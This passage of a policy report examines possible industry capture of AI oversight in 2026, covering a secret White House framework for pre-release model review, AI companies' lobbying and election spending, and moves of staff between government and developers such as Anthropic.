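3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these trusted partners together. They are organisations that receive the model before its general release, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

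The 30 days cover only the time before trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. The benchmark is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as part of a shift in federal policy from making AI behave well to protecting against threats such as cyberattacks.

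Trump's order says that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not lawfully have created one this way. He would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing one that gave him the power, and the order doesn't cite one.

### The White House meeting

Officials finished the framework on time. Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, then met the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House, according to the Chinese business report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (第一财经, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies accepted the arrangement, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present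 when officials discussed the framework itself.

The administration withheld the framework's text, its thresholds, the names of the covered models and the list of trusted partners. But officials told the companies that the administration planned a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

According to leaked details, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration will review it in a secure environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees will have only limited use of it in the meantime. If the reports are right, that limit is a real burden on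 developers, which use unreleased models in their own work, so it is hard to imagine them asking for it.

The framework leaves out open models, also called open-weight models. Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not test those for now.

### How knowing the rules helps

Suppose two developers have equally capable models and both plan to release them to their first customers on 1 October. The first developer attended the briefing. It expects its model to qualify and knows that reviewers want a nearly finished version, so it has one ready by 1 September and releases on time. The second developer learns in late September that officials consider its model a security risk and would like 30 days to review it. It can refuse without knowing what the consequences might be, or accept and release in late October, after its competitor has had almost a month to sign up customers.

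A developer that takes part regularly also learns what the reviewers look for. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers, and Hickok (2026) expects participants to find out how their own models score, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. After several reviews, a company could estimate the threshold, which a newcomer would have to guess, and fix likely problems before its next submission.

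The order gives newcomers some help by letting any developer ask whether its model qualifies. But a small company would have to take an unreleased model to national security officials without having read the terms. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefing would stay out of the review for this reason.

Most small developers don't have a model powerful enough to qualify, so the review would not delay them, but Nolan reported that makers of open models feared losing business to closed models that could be described as "government-approved". Some were also unsure whether they could choose to submit a model. But developers outside the framework avoid its delays, which could help them catch up with the leaders.

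Which effect is larger depends on the customer. A bank might insist on a model that the government has reviewed, while a student running a free model at home would not care. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies currently have to publish results or even say whether a review took place. A customer would therefore often have only the developer's word that a model was approved.

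### Who counts as a trusted partner

Early access to a powerful model is valuable. For example, a security company that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find flaws in widely used software and sell the fixes first. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026 and announced in June that it would expand the group to 200. Anthropic chose the organisations itself, as OpenAI did for a similar programme.

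By July this had changed, and both companies needed government approval for their lists, according to a CNBC report cited in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order doesn't explain how to choose the partners.

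A developer inside the framework can suggest its own customers as partners, and perhaps leave out organisations that work closely with its competitors. Critics have worried more about what officials might do. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use the choice of partners against companies it was in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but refuse it to the Democratic National Committee.

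Neither critic cites a case of favouritism, and outsiders would struggle to find one while the list is secret. Favouritism by officials would also be closer to what McChesney calls rent extraction than to capture.

### The campaign to publish the framework

Five senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, had asked the administration for much of this information the day before the White House meeting. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions, including how the administration would treat developers with comparable models consistently, how a company could appeal, and whether officials kept proper records when they informally told a company to change a model.

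Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold parts of it for security or confidentiality. But they warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. R Street, which fears that safety rules protect large companies, signed alongside Public Citizen and other consumer groups that usually want more regulation. They could agree because publication would help test both sides' fears.

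Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has made the most persistent effort to obtain the documents. It requested them under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. Allen (2026) announced the suit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government quickly produced 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

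In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities;
- documents that identify the trusted partners;
- records that identify the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in these categories, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information noted that the government did this despite the September agreement. The index of withheld records does show that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.

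### The case for secrecy

The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. It relied on three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the seven pages. These cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged communications within government.

Classifying the benchmark makes sense because a hostile government that knew which hacking techniques the tests covered could concentrate on the ones they missed. Developers also need to know that reviewers won't leak their trade secrets, and the order promises to protect their intellectual property.

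These reasons apply to the tests and to the companies' data more than to the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that for decades the American government has published the length of encryption key or the computing performance at which export controls apply, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A company could therefore work out its obligations without learning how officials would test its product. De Mooy thinks the government could do the same for AI by publishing the hacking abilities that trigger a review.

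Publishing a threshold carries some risk, because a developer could deliberately keep a model's measured performance just below it. But the present arrangement doesn't prevent that either, because officials have briefed the companies best able to do it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* also objects that if nobody can see the criteria, people may suspect cronyism whenever a model passes and political punishment whenever one fails.

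Secrecy about testing predates this framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements between NIST and the developers did not provide for public transparency. But CAISI could publish assessments until the White House stopped it in June.

### Is it a licence in practice?

Conner (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the United States now has the equivalent of a licence for AI models, meaning permission that a company must have before it can act. He works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and had already made this argument in its August article.

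Conner begins ten days after Trump denied creating a licence, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 26 June OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they let the president set the standards and decide who gets a model early and when the public can have it, with export controls as an implicit threat to anyone who declines.

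Some conservatives agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary system of advance approval and cites the same two cases. Adam Thierer of R Street called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The government can reply that no company is legally required to submit a model, and that both cases happened before officials had finished the framework. OpenAI seems to have been happier with the process by September, when Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the review "productive". But a company that needs the government's goodwill would probably say the same even if it disliked the process.

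Conner's description fits what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, waited because officials asked it to, and launched after they agreed. The description fits the whole system less well, since it is still unclear what would happen to a company that refused the 30-day review. The arrangement is harsher than a formal licence in one respect, because a company that is refused a licence can usually find out why and challenge the decision, whereas the order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

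So far, the US review has mainly delayed the two leading developers. It could instead help them keep out competitors if it becomes routine for them while other developers still don't understand it. Stigler would have expected an industry to welcome a licence with that effect.

Conner also asks in the Lawfare article whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would help settle whether the companies were following an American rule when AISI lost access to their new models in September.

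### What the companies asked for

The evidence of intent by the industry, which Carpenter and Moss's definition requires, differs from one part of the framework to another.

Companies sought a shorter review. A draft of the order in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order allows 30 days. Trump was due to sign the May draft on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled at the last minute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the cancellation to opposition from technology executives and to the concerns of Trump and his advisers.

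This is the best evidence of industry influence over the framework, though Trump didn't need much persuading, as he said at the time that he didn't want the government to slow innovation. It is also unclear whether the public lost anything. If 30 days is too short for reviewers to find the serious problems, the companies obtained a weaker safeguard than officials had planned. Otherwise, a longer wait would only have delayed useful products.

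The companies had less influence over who would review their models. OpenAI wanted CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, to keep its power, but Trump gave the leading roles to the Treasury and the security agencies and left Commerce with an advisory one. The Hindustan Times reported that analysts thought this could disrupt the companies' plans for releasing models.

The companies also wanted more consistent reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained that reviews were improvised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Partly in response, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, similar to a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Such a regulator would raise a much stronger suspicion of capture than the framework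 does, because the companies would help run it.

Companies may also have sought the exclusion of open-weight models, but the leading closed developers are probably not the ones who benefit from it. On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and about 20 others published a letter urging policymakers to protect open-weight AI (AI News, 2026). Eleven days later, officials said they would not review such models. The letter may have influenced them, or they may have seen little point in reviewing a model before release if its Chinese equivalent was already free to download.

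None of these accounts shows a company asking for the rules to be secret. The order told officials to design the framework with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may have influenced the framework earlier, since officials discussed a possible order with them in the spring. But a company that had negotiated the final text would normally have seen it.

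The large companies therefore seem to have seen the rules early because officials wanted their models and invited them. This advantage could still harm competition. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. The large companies could also deliberately prolong this accidental advantage by lobbying to keep the framework secret.

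### Documents that would settle the question

| Document | What would suggest that companies sought the advantage | What would suggest that it fell to them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' comments on drafts of the order and framework | Requests for secrecy, or for thresholds that suited their own products | Requests for publication, or no comments on secrecy at all |
| Emails about whom to invite on 4 August | A company urging officials to leave out its competitors | Officials inviting whoever had the most capable models |
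| Nominations for trusted partners | Developers blocking organisations that work with competitors | Officials applying the same security criteria to every candidate |

A list of when each company submitted a model and when the government finished reviewing it would help too. If large companies' reviews usually took ten days and newcomers' took 30, the large companies would have a real advantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

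Protect Democracy's lawsuit could produce some of this evidence, because a judge can examine the government's reasons for withholding records and order it to release any it has wrongly withheld. One of these is a draft of the order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, which might show how far officials had already moved towards a shorter review. But the narrowed request covers only what the government wrote and what it gave to companies, so even a complete victory in court might reveal the rules but not which companies, if any, had written to ask for them.

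## Do lobbying, campaign money and job moves change decisions?

Developers' spending and hiring are much better documented in public than their private requests to governments. AI companies are spending record amounts on lobbying in Washington, the technology industry has put even more into elections, and Anthropic has hired a former British prime minister. But the records rarely show that any of this changed a decision, and some of the industry's biggest efforts have failed.

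### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. In the table, the January to March figures come from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The April to June figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
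|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, records for both (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Anthropic had spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). But the older companies still spend far more over a full year. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.62 million and OpenAI $2.99 million, according to Issue One.

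These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, so much of Meta's spending may have gone on other subjects, such as children's safety online. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

Official lobbying figures can be hard to add up. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in the three filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a definition from tax law, while the other two companies used the one in lobbying law.

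The subjects of the lobbying are more relevant to a possible trade. OpenAI's third-quarter filing covers both copyright and cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The company contacted Congress, the White House and several departments, including Commerce, which houses CAISI. So OpenAI discussed copyright and model testing with the federal government in the same quarter. But it would have had to report both even if different people had raised them in unrelated meetings, and the filing doesn't show whether anyone connected them. Listing a subject also doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular measure, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

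Some AI companies favour more oversight, according to POGO's article, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's lobbying has focused on promoting AI safety and tighter regulation, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), so an increase in its lobbying budget could mean more pressure for rules.

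### Lobbying in Brussels

In Brussels, Meta declares an annual lobbying budget of more than €10 million and Microsoft declares €7 million, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Google raised its declared budget by €1 million in a year. It was one of ten technology companies and associations that together spent €49 million (Euronews, 2025). Agence Europe describes OpenAI and Anthropic as recent arrivals that have added to the industry's spending. In Germany's lobbying register, OpenAI declared between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

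The Brussels figures are less reliable than the American ones. Companies declare their own budgets, and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, says the register has too few staff to check them. LobbyControl thought at least 16 of the 189 organisations that declared €1 million or more had given implausibly high figures, and it suspects other large lobbies of declaring too little.

LobbyControl argues that the spending is getting results. Its main example on AI is the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that would weaken parts of the AI Act and data protection law. The Commission held five workshops while drafting it. Of the 138 participants, 114 represented companies and nine represented civil society organisations. LobbyControl also says the proposal closely matches what large technology companies had asked for.

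The workshops gave companies a good opportunity to influence the details, but the Commission may have chosen its direction before the lobbying intensified. In September 2024 its adviser Mario Draghi named the AI Act and data protection as targets for deregulation, less than two weeks before Meta began a campaign against European AI rules. LobbyControl itself describes the industry as "pushing at an open door", which suggests that the Commission might have taken the same direction with less lobbying. Meta also complained that the resulting package "falls significantly short".

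### Money for the 2026 elections

The industry has spent much more on American elections than on lobbying. By April 2026 it had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterms, according to Tech Oversight. These campaign groups can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The five companies in the table spent about $34 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, less than a fifth as much.

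The best-known group, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million by November 2025, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. It generally opposes AI regulation and supports candidates who agree. An affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to support state candidates who favour AI.

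Leading the Future launched a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and would ban the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future said the bill would slow American progress and help China.

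Defeating Bores could not have stopped the bill, which was already awaiting the governor's signature, so a more plausible aim was to discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar bills. Tech Oversight quotes a report that describes the industry as preparing to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power". If this works, the main effect will be that some bills are never introduced, and election results won't show that. A legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide to avoid the subject, even if the colleague wins.

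### Who gives regulators evidence

Industry influence is easier to see in public comments. When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them before it decides. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by counting the sources that commenters cited.

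The researchers, at the University of Washington, searched for federal proposals and requests for information that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They found 40, from ten agencies, which had received 13,698 comments. They removed near-identical comments from organised campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations. In documents the researchers had also marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their type.

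Tran and colleagues sorted the commenters into six groups and compared how often each cited research articles, laws, government documents and websites. Their statistical models adjusted for each comment's length, the organisation that wrote it and the proposal it addressed.

| Commenter | Citations per comment (business = 1) | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About eight times as many research articles as businesses |
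| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | More of every type of source |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | More than three times as many government documents |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | More than three times as many legal sources |
| Businesses | 1 | Mostly websites |
| Individuals | 0.6 | Fewer of every type of source |

A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not using public comments alone to overwhelm agencies with information. They see civil society organisations, which cite many kinds of source, as what the political scientist Roger Pielke calls "honest brokers", who widen the choices in front of a decision-maker. They see businesses, which rely more on status and experience, as his "issue advocates", who narrow those choices to support a particular policy. This is a generous reading of civil society,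 since an advocacy group can cite 20 sources that all support its own position. Tran and colleagues accept that they measured only the capacity to widen the evidence and did not record which policies a comment supported.

Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. More than half of the 779 organisations in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. The researchers therefore see the risk of information capture as coming from a small set of organisations, not from industry as a whole. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. But the 64% is a share of only 117 citations, and they present it as a subject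 for further study.

The results are limited evidence about frontier developers because the business group includes companies of every kind, and OpenAI and Anthropic are only a small part of it. Counting citations also misses information that only a developer has. Anthropic's 2025 warning to the White House about biological weapons, for example, relied partly on its own tests. A company reporting unpublished results has nothing to cite, yet officials may find those results more persuasive than a long list of articles. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

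The study also cannot show whether comments changed any final rule. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to regulation, so the researchers had no outcomes to compare. Research on other subjects is divided. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect themselves in court. An agency that quotes a company at length may therefore be explaining why it rejected the company's request.

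### From government to Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Former British ministers have to seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking such jobs, and its letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), explains how officials assessed the risks. The Cabinet Office said Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had never met the company alone. He had met Amodei and other AI executives together at the Downing Street discussion in May 2023. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office.

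It was more worried about what he could do for Anthropic next. The company had a significant interest in British policy during an intense debate over AI regulation, and people might think a former prime minister was giving it unfair access. The committee therefore set these conditions:

- Sunak may never use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help it or start any contact with government on its behalf.
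- For the same period, he could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- His role had to be limited for those two years to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

Anthropic agreed in writing to keep Sunak away from lobbying, and he said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. All but the first condition lasted two years from when he left office in July 2024, so they expired in July 2026, less than a year after the committee wrote its letter. A separate parliamentary rule still bars MPs from paid lobbying.

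The letter is fairly good evidence against an explicit exchange between Sunak and Anthropic, although the committee relied heavily on what Sunak, the company and the Cabinet Office told it. The letter can't rule out a subtler effect on his successors. A minister who sees a former prime minister take a job at a developer may hope for a similar job later and avoid antagonising the company. Nobody would have to offer anything, and the minister might not notice being influenced.

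Matt Clifford's move caused more trouble because he tried to hold both jobs. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In early September 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. Anthropic said that, under an arrangement with the business department, he would take no part in ARIA business involving the company.

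Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what would prevent Clifford from sharing, even by accident, commercially valuable information obtained through ARIA. Stepping out of discussions about Anthropic would not have solved that problem, because a chair who learns which chip designs or training methods ARIA is funding at other organisations has information that could help any developer.

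Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September. That day Liam Byrne wrote to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to ask when ministers had learned of the job, how they had assessed the conflict and whether they would publish the advice they had received. Byrne also complained in the letter (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026) that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

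Neither MP alleged that Clifford had done Anthropic a favour. His appointment is better evidence of officials' attitudes than of a favour, because the government reportedly considered the arrangement acceptable until it became public. In the same week, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. One would not expect a company that was trading access for influence to hire a well-connected adviser and withhold a model, though the White House may have had more to do with the decision to withhold it than Anthropic did.

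### From Anthropic to government

Collin Burns went in the opposite direction, working at OpenAI and Anthropic before becoming director of CAISI. He gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job, but the White House removed him after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

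An official's past employer can be a legitimate concern, and Burns would have overseen tests of his former colleagues' models. But if the report is right, the administration was worried about ties to one company it was fighting rather than industry ties in general. CAISI's head of AI safety had also come from a developer, OpenAI. The case shows that placing a former employee in government doesn't always help a company. Burns lost the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and CAISI lost a director who knew how developers build these models.

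The main defence of appointing people from AI companies is that governments need staff who have trained frontier models. They know which internal records to ask for and how a developer might produce a reassuring result by testing a weaker version of a model. A regulator without that knowledge would have to rely on the company's explanation. Very few people have this experience, and most of them gained it at the companies that governments want to test. Excluding them could therefore make a testing body more dependent on industry, even though its staff would look more independent.

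This defence applies much better to Burns, who was bringing technical knowledge into government, than to Clifford or Sunak, who were taking knowledge of government to a company. Officials need to be able to leave, because few specialists would accept a public salary if it meant never working in their field again. That argument is strongest for technical staff, and it doesn't explain why the chair of a public research agency should also lobby for a developer.

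Selling shares, as Burns did, removes a financial interest but not old friendships or shared assumptions. It is hard to predict whether these make a tester more lenient, since some people leave a company because they distrust it. The best evidence would be a comparison of what former company employees and other testers find in the same model, but no testing body has published one.

### Why spending and decisions are hard to connect

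Companies spend most on lobbying when they are most threatened, so heavy lobbying often comes before a defeat. Anthropic's record lobbying spending between April and June 2026 coincided with the export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline. Rules on releasing new models then became one of the industry's main lobbying subjects, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A simple comparison of spending and results could wrongly suggest that the lobbying caused the controls.

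Suppose a company faces 20 bills. Ten are serious threats, each with a 60% chance of passing, and the company lobbies against all of them. It ignores the other ten, which each have a 10% chance. If lobbying halves a bill's chance of passing, about three of the ten bills the company fought will become law, instead of six. About one of the ten it ignored will pass. Someone who saw only that more of the opposed bills passed might think that lobbying had backfired.

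The opposite mistake is to credit lobbying with decisions politicians would have made anyway. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI, and that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing. It says the companies bought this access. But President Trump already wanted light regulation and a fast-growing AI industry, so he may have chosen these executives because he agreed with them.

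Companies would spend heavily on lobbying even if it almost always failed, so their spending doesn't show that they expect it to work. Anthropic spent about $5.7 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Lobbying at that cost would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of avoiding one payment of that size by even half a percentage point.

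To better judge whether lobbying changes decisions, researchers would need to compare similar decisions that differed mainly in how much companies had lobbied, or drafts of a single measure from before and after a meeting with companies. The second method is more practical for AI. The review period in the June executive order was cut after industry objected to a draft, and that change is more informative than any spending total.

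### Where influence has failed

The industry's clearest defeat has been on its main goal in Washington, stopping states from passing their own AI laws. OpenAI lobbied for this, Build American AI advertised for it and the White House was sympathetic, but by April 2026 the effort had failed twice in Congress, according to TechCentral.ie.

Money has not reliably protected individual companies either. TechCentral.ie named Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among Trump's biggest donors, yet two months later his administration delayed the company's GPT-5.6. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first three quarters of 2026 and received much harsher treatment. In Britain, developers' offers of investment did not save the copyright exception they wanted.

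The record third quarter of 2026 produced mixed results for AI companies. On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House that their companies would regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company hoping to avoid enforceable rules would welcome that agreement, though Anthropic had asked for compulsory rules. But the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy, which neither is likely to have wanted.

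These failures count against the idea that AI companies can simply buy the policies they want. They are weaker evidence against capture, because a company that loses in one part of government can try another. Trump's order to challenge state AI laws in court, for example, gave the industry part of what Congress had refused.

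## Safeguards proposed to keep oversight independent

No proposed safeguard blocks every way companies might influence their overseers. A legal duty to provide models for testing would remove the threat of losing access, on which an implicit bargain depends. Publication is the main defence against an explicit exchange of access for favourable treatment. Most of the other proposals would give governments their own money, experts and testers so that they depend less on companies.

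### A legal duty to provide models

If the law required developers to submit their models for testing, a minister could make decisions they disliked without losing access. A company would also have less to offer in an explicit exchange, because it would already have to provide that access. Testers would still depend on the developer for help understanding an unfamiliar model.

The British MPs who complained about AISI's lack of statutory powers want a duty of this kind, and so does at least one developer. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed independent safety testing backed by government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams. He also proposed requiring companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.

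The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how well these powers work.

The main objection to letting outsiders examine a model closely is security. Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test has ended. They suggest giving each evaluator only the access a particular test needs, for a fixed time. They studied private evaluators, but a thief could also use a government tester's password.

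### Publishing agreements and meetings

A company and a minister are less likely to agree on an improper favour if they have to publish the terms. Britain has published its memoranda with developers, while the American testing agreements are public only in summary.

Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco industry, which have called for binding rules on how governments deal with companies. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty commits governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, and its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary and to do so openly. Limiting contact is harder with AI because AISI can't test an unreleased model without talking to its developer, whereas a health ministry can measure the harm from smoking without a cigarette company's help.

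Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One, at a European think tank, thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another was more hopeful and said that two American laws, one on lobbying and one on foreign agents, are effective because officials enforce them strictly.

Publishing the agreements would also fail to reveal an implicit bargain. A list of every model that a developer withheld from testers, with the date and the reason, would be more useful because outsiders could check whether access shrank after decisions the companies disliked. AISI could also publish a yearly count of the findings it kept private, without revealing what they were.

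### Separating testers from promoters

Separating model testing from industry promotion would reduce the conflict of interest that existed in Britain in 2025, when DSIT both ran AISI and wanted AI companies to invest. Such a conflict is a form of dependence that can exist without any bargain between government and developers.

In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Oliver Ilott went from running AISI to overseeing the department's AI policy. Both appointments brought testers closer to ministers who wanted AI companies to invest, though neither shows that anyone softened a finding.

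Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would make the institute an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. MPs now want a separate regulator, which would mean that one body tests models and another decides on their release.

The United States tried separating promotion from regulation in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission did both until 1974, when Congress split up the agency and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Complaints continued after the split. In 2007 Barack Obama, then running for president, called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a captive of the industry.

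Distance from ministers can also reduce testers' influence. Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI after AISI wrote to him directly about the limits of current safety techniques, and a body further from ministers might have struggled to get his attention.

### Rules on conflicts and job moves

Cooling-off rules make officials wait before they join a company they have dealt with, or before they lobby for it. The wait makes it harder for the company to reward an official with a job, whether it has promised one or the official only hopes for one.

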